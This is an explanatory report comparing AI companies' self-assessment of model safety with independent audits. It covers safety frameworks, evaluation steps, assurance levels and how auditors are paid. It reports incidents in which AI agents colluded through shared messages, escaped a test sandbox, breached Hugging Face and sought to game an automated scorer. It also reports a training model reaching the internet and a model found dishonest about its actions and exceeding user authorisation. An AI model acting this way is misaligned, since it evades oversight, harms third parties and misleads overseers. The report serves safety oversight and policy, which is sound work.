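# Self-Assessment and Independent Evaluation of AI Safety, and the Risk of a Race to the Bottom in Standards

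## What is assessed before an AI model is released, and by whom

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before releasing a new model, they test what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold up. The most serious concerns are that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or that it could act against its developer's intentions. Most of this testing is self-assessment, meaning that the company that built the model also runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether they are good enough. Outside bodies also take part, mostly at the company's invitation.

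A company's safety framework is a published document that sets out which risks the company tests for, what results call for stronger safeguards, and who decides. A safeguard is any measure intended to stop people from misusing a model, or to stop the model from acting against its developer's intentions. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and using software to scan conversations for signs of weapons work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what the frameworks have in common, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing and an intention not to underestimate a model's abilities. Companies write these frameworks themselves and revise them often. Anthropic put nine versions of its framework into effect between September 2023 and July 2026.

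### From training to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out the steps from training a new model to releasing it, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a somewhat different process. In both, the company has to use its judgement at nearly every step.

OpenAI decides which dangers to test for before it runs the first test. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, an area must pose a risk of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also meet four other criteria. When the company revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the list. Dangers that are not on the list have no threshold to cross, so the choice of what to track matters as much as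 any test score.

Capability tests come next, and staff begin with automated ones, which are large sets of questions and tasks that software can score. In biology, these might cover how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. In cybersecurity, the model may have to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that runs its own tests of leading models, describes slower methods. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift study, researchers compare people using the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute allowed one to two weeks for an automated round, including reporting, and several weeks for the most in-depth assessments.

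Testers must also judge how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. A model can score badly even if it has the ability being tested, because the testers prompted it poorly or because its training makes it refuse. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. There is no agreement on how much effort is enough, and a company that stops early will tend to get a reassuring result.

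The company then compares the results with its thresholds. OpenAI has two for each area. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat, and "Critical" if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs them alongside all the other evidence and its confidence in the tests, then makes what the framework calls a holistic judgement. The committee can also ask for more research.

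In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened security and paused the Astra work that fell short of the new requirements, but it had not classified the model as Critical. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical finding obliges OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards to match. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached that level or only might have, and therefore whether this obligation applies. Anthropic has also found such judgments difficult. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic,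 2026).

If the model has crossed a threshold, the company assesses its safeguards. It identifies how the harm could occur, matches safeguards to each path, and chooses how to measure them and what counts as a pass. It might try to show that the model refuses dangerous requests even when malicious users try to trick it, or that monitoring would catch those users in time. If the concern is a misaligned model, one that pursues ends its developer did not intend, the company might try to show that the people and software overseeing the model would detect and stop a harmful act. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical limit, and the Safety Advisory Group decides when a model has met the standard. The group also considers what rivals have already released. If another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable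 safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as it announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the final decision normally belongs to executives who are also responsible for commercial success. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

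Companies often publish a "system card" with a new model that includes test results. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the card can contain little about how the testers reached those results. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model, but it may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models together.

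Companies also largely decide whether anyone outside checks their work. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officials or trustees decide whether a report meets those conditions, although the trust can also request a review at any time.

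### What an examiner can examine, and who the examiner is

Most of the steps above assess either the model or its safeguards. Both affect safety, since strong safeguards may make a model with alarming abilities reasonably safe, and weak ones may leave a less capable model unsafe. The company's practices can also be assessed, including who can use an unreleased model, what the company monitors, how staff respond to a warning, and whether the company does what its framework promises. This requires documents and interviews more than test scores. When an outsider checks practices against a stated standard using non-public information, the check is usually called an audit. Anthropic undertakes to commission something close to an audit about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether they made anyone safer.

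People in the field usually call an evaluation "third-party" or "independent" if the AI company neither owns nor controls the evaluator, even if the company chose the evaluator and is paying it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish. Some assessors run their own tests on the model, some are specialists who try it on problems from their own field, and others only review OpenAI's methods, which is useful when repeating an experiment would take equipment that few outsiders have.

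Examiners with no such contract are more independent, but rarely completely so. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government and has no product to sell, but it works with the companies to test models before release. Outside examiners need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, so they depend on the developer even if they take no money from it.

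### Models at work before release

The route just described puts the heaviest testing shortly before release, when the company's own staff may already have been using the model for months. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the risks of this internal use. Researchers often work with versions that never refuse requests, which an insider could abuse or a thief could steal. Models also write much of the code that companies use to build their successors; Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code. A flaw or sabotage in that code could affect both the next model and the evidence about whether it is safe. Some models never go on sale, so they never undergo release testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to a new aircraft crashing on a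 test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

The frameworks deal with this only in part. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases. Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on, but this depends on Anthropic noticing the greater risks. By November 2026, after an accident, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by the public, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

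### How the question became urgent

In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included model evaluations and red teaming, according to a UK government paper from later that year. Anthropic published its safety framework that September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance, describes Anthropic as the first company to publish one. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its own framework, which set up the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. More companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had them.

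When rules among competitors are voluntary, one worry is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its standards because it expects to lose ground to rivals that lower theirs. Suppose two haulage firms bid for the same contract, and one quotes a lower price because it lets its drivers skip their rest breaks. The other would prefer rested drivers, but it does the same to stay in business. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the phrase in their frameworks to describe something they want to avoid.

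For three years, this debate was mostly about what might happen. Then, in July 2026, an incident occurred while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools) must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the incident involved a research prototype that the company never planned to release. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898.

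From 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system. Within days, some had reached the internet, broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

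Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert three days later, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and it traced the attack to its own models on 20 July. The tests had run without the safeguards OpenAI applies to public products, because their purpose was to measure the models' full ability. They had also run without its software for monitoring agents' reasoning, which OpenAI later calculated would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. One internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders handling the first security response in July did not understand what it meant. These are OpenAI's own findings, and METR and Redwood did not set out to check them. If they are right, the main problem was the company's practices rather than a misread test result, and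 no release test would have caught it, because nobody was planning a release.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused some training and began rewriting its framework, and that Anthropic said its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. On 29 September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reported that their promises included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

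People disagree about who should assess AI models. Some would leave it to the companies, which know their models best and can test them earliest. Others want independent auditors with access to non-public information, and some of them want the law to require such audits. Fathom, a nonprofit, has pushed for legislation under which private verification organisations, licensed by government, would check developers' work. Others want government to do the testing itself. Another proposal is for the leading companies to jointly write standards and set up a body to apply them. Some evaluators doubt that anyone, inside or outside a company, can use existing tests to show that a system is safe.

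## The case for companies assessing their own safety

AI companies defend an arrangement in which their own staff do most of the testing, and the company decides when outsiders come in, what they see and what follows from their findings. Hardly anyone argues for excluding outsiders entirely. OpenAI offers payment to outside testers, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has published a report on how to use them. Defending this arrangement involves two claims: that companies should run most of the tests, and that they should have the final say on the results. Most of the usual arguments are about the first claim.

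### Knowledge of the system

The people who built a model know how they trained it, which faults they have already seen and where a test might mislead. They may also be the only ones with the equipment some tests require. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Its staff retrained the model to see whether it could reach the "High" threshold in areas such as biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the major AI companies could run an experiment of that size, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

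This is a good argument for having OpenAI run the experiment. But people who could not have run it still found flaws in it, so OpenAI's greater knowledge of the system is no reason for it to be the only judge of the results. Familiarity can even make flaws harder to see, because the people who design a test tend to share its assumptions. OpenAI lists protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for inviting outsiders.

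A company also learns from using its own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group of employees tried out a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that no outsider was in a position to notice. OpenAI then paused access and built new tests.

### Testing throughout training

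A developer can examine a model while it is still being trained. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, explains that the company tracks signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next and uses them in deciding whether to continue or change a run. An examiner who arrives two weeks before release sees only the finished model and may struggle to work out what the training rewarded.

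This advantage comes from access, though, which a company can share with outsiders so that they can also test during training. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive saved copies of a model from different points in its training, along with source code and training data, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

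### Speed

In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a mistake in the company's network settings and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has also built a control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Its staff have standing instructions to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

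Somebody inside the company needs the power to stop a model at once, because an auditor who had to request the logs and write a report would be too slow. Decisions to release a model or restart training after a pause are different, because they take days or weeks anyway and are hard to undo. OpenAI resumed training in October, and waiting for an outside review first would not have made the September emergency any worse.

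Being able to act quickly also helps only if the company wants to act. At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had found it less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the decision but noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described it as normal business, since users would not have liked the model. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers did want.

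### Secrecy

Each additional person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. A thief who obtained the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without any safeguards. Rivals would like to know how the company trained it. Test results can also be dangerous if they reveal which questions get useful answers about weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and only after they have shown that they can protect it.

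These risks are serious, but they vary with the kind of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, proposes standard tiers, ranging from "black-box" access, where a tester sends the model questions and reads its answers, to "white-box" access, where the tester can study its inner workings. RUSI recommends that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluations. A tester who works on the company's own machines for a limited time never needs a copy of the weights.

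Secrecy is sometimes a reason to bring outsiders in. The Forum points out that they may be especially useful in classified areas, where developers lack the data or expertise. A government scientist with a security clearance may know what building a particular weapon involves, while the company's own staff may not be allowed to know. The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit the number of outside examiners and vet them carefully, but not to exclude them altogether.

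### Scarce expertise

Few organisations can assess AI safety to a high standard. The Frontier Model Forum says that people with both deep knowledge of a field such as biology and skill at drawing out a model's abilities are scarce. If every release needed a full outside assessment, companies might wait months for one or settle for a superficial check that reassured people more than it should.

The shortage of AI specialists matters more for some audits than for others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three kinds. Auditing a model's behaviour requires these specialists, and the findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways round the safeguards. Auditing the systems around a model, such as access controls and activity logs, draws largely on skills that ordinary IT and security auditors have.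 Auditing governance, such as who can approve a release and whether warnings reach them, is cheaper still. If OpenAI's account of the July break-in at Hugging Face is right, the main failures were in systems and governance, so a lack of AI specialists would not have ruled out a useful outside check. The shortage should also ease if there is steady demand for the work. For now, it is a reason to save the specialists for the most capable models.

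### Liability and reputation

Liability would be the strongest argument for giving a company the final say on whether its models are safe. If a company pays for the harm its models cause, it already has good reason to judge them carefully, and outside approval would add little. The costs can be large. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, with its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. OpenAI has spent heavily on precautions since July. It estimates that the new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

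However, the threat of paying damages works best when harm is quick, easy to trace and small enough that the company can afford to pay for it. If a model teaches someone a laboratory technique and that person uses it in an attack five years later, the executives who approved the release may have left. If a model writes slightly insecure code for thousands of businesses, each loses a little, and few will sue or even find out why they were hacked.

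The harm may also exceed what the company could pay. Imagine a company worth $200 billion whose new model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $20 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the company. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". Liability deters least for the severe harms that OpenAI's framework tracks. Mowshowitz similarly argues that some accidental damage during training might be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but that damage without a limit is "a very different situation".

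Another weakness of concern for reputation is that it depends on the public finding out about problems. The public first learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face. A near miss that only the company knows about does not hurt its reputation, which is a reason to want someone outside the company checking too.

### Checks inside the company

A company that makes the final decision about its own safety can still make it harder for its staff to reach a convenient answer. One way is to set up an internal audit function, as Schuett recommends in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Listed companies and banks commonly have one. The safety team designs tests, helps choose safeguards and advises executives. Internal auditors instead check whether the safety team ran the tests that the company committed to in its safety framework, whether it missed any risks, and whether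 executives followed the rules. They report to the board of directors rather than to senior management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggests that they could hire a red team to look for risks that everyone else had overlooked.

Auditors checking how warnings travel through OpenAI might have followed up the May sighting of the agents' message board before the July attack. But they would need to work quickly, because an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues puts major model releases about 110 days apart, so an annual audit could miss three of them. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, which lets the company keep its most sensitive information among a few people.

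Schuett acknowledges that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it and that its quality depends on the auditors. It also relies on directors who are prepared to overrule the executives. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets the companies choose who does the assessment.

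A company can also write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In a safety case, the company has to explain why it thinks its evidence is good enough, which a list of test scores leaves readers to guess. To argue that a model cannot escape its test environment, for example, the company would have to explain what the barriers are, how it tested them and what it assumes about the model's abilities. A critic could then challenge any of those points.

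OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, called a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The guidelines cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes how the review should work. A colleague writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and auditors get enough access to check it.

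OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because new abilities keep emerging. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model by staff or the public. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. A written dissent should improve the argument, but everyone who can block the run still works for OpenAI.

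*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, extends review to the later stages. During research, the company does not yet trust a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed computing environments without live internet access. OpenAI has its strongest models try repeatedly to break out of these sandboxes. Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, and OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour and on limits to what it can do. The safety review makes the company check the evidence before this wider access begins. OpenAI adds that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" look at these decisions, but does not promise that they will.

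### What the Frontier Model Forum wants from outsiders

The Forum's report supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts" to complement a company's internal work, not replace it. It gives outside assessors three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking work the company has already done. Assessors might rerun a test in which a model fell just short of a threshold, or ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes. They might also review how the company reasoned from the results to its decision. The Forum reports that rerunning tests often turns up mistakes in how the company ran them, or shows that a small change in wording alters the result. Reviewing documents is less reliable, because they describe how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work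 in practice.

For robustness, assessors use their own methods to test the model or try to break its safeguards. If they reach the same conclusion as the company using different methods, that conclusion is more credible. The Forum would also let a company's own employees do some of this work, provided they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests.

Supplementation means lending the company skills or staff it lacks. A virologist might help design a test that the company then runs and interprets. This can make a self-assessment much better, but nobody outside the company has checked the conclusion. So when a company announces that third parties took part in its testing, their role matters a good deal.

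None of the three functions gives an assessor a say in whether the model goes on sale. The developer chooses when to involve outsiders and how deeply. The Forum presents its report as a description of current practice rather than as binding standards, so a developer that expected an unwelcome finding would be free to decide that the context was not appropriate for outside assessment.

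## The case for independent auditors

Most calls for independent auditors stem from the worry that a company that controls every stage of testing can reach a reassuring conclusion about its own model without anyone lying. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that frontier developers largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public learns and how to interpret the results.

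Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, is a prominent advocate of outside audits. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that is trying to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal" (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). AVERI studies and promotes audits but does not carry them out. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch. Some of this came from current and former employees of AI companies, and some from donors with a stake in the outcome, such as the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for auditors to check against.

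### Where commercial pressure enters

Suppose a company is testing whether its safeguards would stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. The company wants the answer to be yes, and this preference can affect the result at several points in the test.

An AI developer's staff tend to pick tests they know how to run, aimed at attacks they have already thought of. They might check whether the model refuses a dangerous question but never try splitting a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests sent from several accounts, as real attackers have done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to groupthink, in which people in close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings.

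Testers then have to decide how hard to try to break the safeguard. One that survives two days of attack might not survive two weeks. If the people who built it also decide when to stop attacking it, they have little reason to continue once it seems to work.

Safety evaluation results are often ambiguous. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology depends on what counts as "meaningful" help, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a modest improvement in a laboratory exercise qualifies. Someone who hopes to release the model may accept a reassuring score at once but ask for more research after an alarming one.

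The company also chooses what to publish. It can leave out a failed test or make it sound minor. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders who rely on public information usually cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result.

A launch date makes all of this worse. A team with ten days left will drop a test that takes three weeks, spend less time attacking the safeguards and settle a doubtful result without further study. It may also have to write the public report before the last results arrive. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early. Everyone in the company can see the immediate drawbacks of delaying a launch, but nobody sees an accident that the delay prevented.

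Little of this requires dishonesty. A dishonest company says its safeguard works when it knows it fails, whereas people with motivated judgement sincerely believe the convenient answer because they have demanded less evidence for it. The two problems need different remedies. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which testers write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. This makes it harder to move the pass mark afterwards, but it would not stop someone willing to falsify the results. To catch that person, an auditor needs original records and the freedom to question staff.

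### How much a "pass" is worth

A hypothetical example shows how selective reporting can weaken a company's assurance. Of 1,000 safeguards, 10% are inadequate. A tester flags 80% of the inadequate ones and wrongly flags 10% of the adequate ones.

| | Inadequate | Adequate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All safeguards | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the tester | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Announced as a "pass" if the company reports every flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
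| Announced as a "pass" if the company reports half its flags | 60 | 855 | 915 |

If the company reports every flag, 20 of the 830 safeguards that pass are inadequate, so the chance that a passing safeguard is inadequate is 2.4%. If it reports only half of the flags, another 40 inadequate safeguards and 45 adequate ones are counted as passes, and the chance rises to 6.6% (60 ÷ 915). A pass still gives the public some evidence that the safeguard is adequate, since the chance was 10% before testing, but much less than it seems to.

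The calculation assumes that the company hides flags at random, announces each hidden flag as a pass and repairs nothing in between. The result depends heavily on which flags it hides. If the company hid only 85 false alarms, a pass would leave a 2.2% chance of inadequacy. If it hid all 80 correct flags, perhaps because those problems were the most expensive to fix, and five false alarms, the chance would be 10.9%, slightly worse than with no test.

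Half-hearted testing can be as harmful as concealing results. Suppose the testers stop early and catch only 40% of the inadequate safeguards, but the company publishes every flag. Then 60 inadequate safeguards pass alongside 810 adequate ones, so a safeguard that passes has a 6.9% chance of being inadequate. An auditor who checked only whether the company had published all its results would find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to repeat some tests or attack the safeguards independently to notice the problem.

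Customers cannot tell from the word "pass" which of these companies they are dealing with. Brundage and colleagues argue that this puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because they pay for thorough testing while less careful rivals make the same claims for less money. A credible audit would let careful developers prove that their testing was more thorough.

### What a frontier AI audit would involve

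Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, such as regulations, industry best practice and the company's own policies. The auditor must be a third party, which rules out a company's internal audit team, and must have "deep, secure access to non-public information".

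Many people call an assessment an "audit" even when no independent outsider conducts it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents it reviewed did not specify an auditor's role.

The proposed audits would cover four categories of risk:

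- **Intentional misuse**, such as using a model for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as an AI agent deleting important files or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.
- **Information security**, including theft of a model's weights or users' data, and sabotage of a model.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

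This list is broader than most safety frameworks. When Brundage and colleagues compared it with leading developers' policies, they found that the policies fully covered only information security. The list omits gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since these changes are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

The proposal also calls for auditors to examine the whole company rather than one model. An auditor who is right about the model can still misjudge the company, which the proposal calls an "abstraction error". It gives four ways this can happen. The auditor might examine a well-behaved public product while the company runs a riskier research model internally. The company might change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately might be dangerous together, as when software links a model's harmless-looking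 steps into a harmful task. Or the company might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights where a thief could copy them.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine models and software, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware records can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned, and interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedures. OpenAI's July accident, which mostly involved a research prototype rather than a product, is a good argument for this approach.

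### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean three weeks of questioning a model or years of access to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell the difference. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's own claims.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
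| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months. Black-box access to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched on or off, and limited internal information | Most of the company's statements | Already possible |
| 2: moderate | Months. Partial access to the model's inner workings, plus logs, unredacted safety cases and staff interviews | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
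| 3: high | Several years. White-box access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Very little, apart from well-studied cryptography and the absence of wholly new ways to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

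After three weeks of work, a Level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An audit at this level would catch obvious dangers and glaring gaps in the company's documents. It could miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and it would reveal little about the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first Level 1 audits.

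At Level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure. They also check that the model they examined is the one the public is using. They can then detect careless testing, selective reporting of favourable results, and differences between policy and practice. A company determined to hide a training run could probably still do so.

Level 3 is meant to expose most concealment. For instance, the auditor could confirm that the company had disclosed every training run above an agreed size. At Level 4, the auditor's conclusion should hold even if a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this much certainty to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

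They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered Level 3 very difficult at best and Level 4 infeasible. The audits within reach are therefore much better at catching carelessness and motivated judgement than at catching fraud. Level 2 is much better than Level 1 at catching motivated judgement, because a Level 1 auditor still accepts most of what the company says about its work.

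### Paying the auditor, and checking the auditor's work

An outside auditor can have a conflict of interest too. Under an "auditee pays" arrangement, the company chooses its auditor and pays the bill. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that auditors competing for such clients will put speed and low prices ahead of safety, and points to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Making the fee independent of the result does not solve this, because the auditor may still want next year's contract.

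Brundage and colleagues suggest several precautions for auditors whom companies pay directly. Auditors should disclose their financial ties, keep audits separate from consulting and observe a waiting period before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors should also avoid depending on one client for much of their income, but this is difficult when there are so few frontier developers. Other industries often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and Brundage and colleagues concede that auditors of frontier AI may need a higher limit.

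It would be better if someone other than the audited company paid for the audit. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want an accurate audit. But like developers, they have no financial reason to care about damage beyond the most they could have to pay. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well these alternatives work and do not choose between them, though they want progress on the question by the end of 2026. At Level 3, they would not let the audited company pay directly.

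Kalkar and colleagues have since detailed how a shared fund could operate. The law would require developers to pay into it, and an administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would choose which evaluator examines each developer. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among those competent to do the work. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing stages of the approved plan, whatever they found.

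Paying evaluators from a fund would remove their incentive to please a client, but they would still depend on the developer for access. They therefore also need a right of access and a way to settle disputes about it.

Someone also has to check that the auditors do good work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron and other accounting scandals to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit with standards approved by government. It would accredit auditors and inspect their work, and it could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. One way to test an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether they reached the same conclusion.

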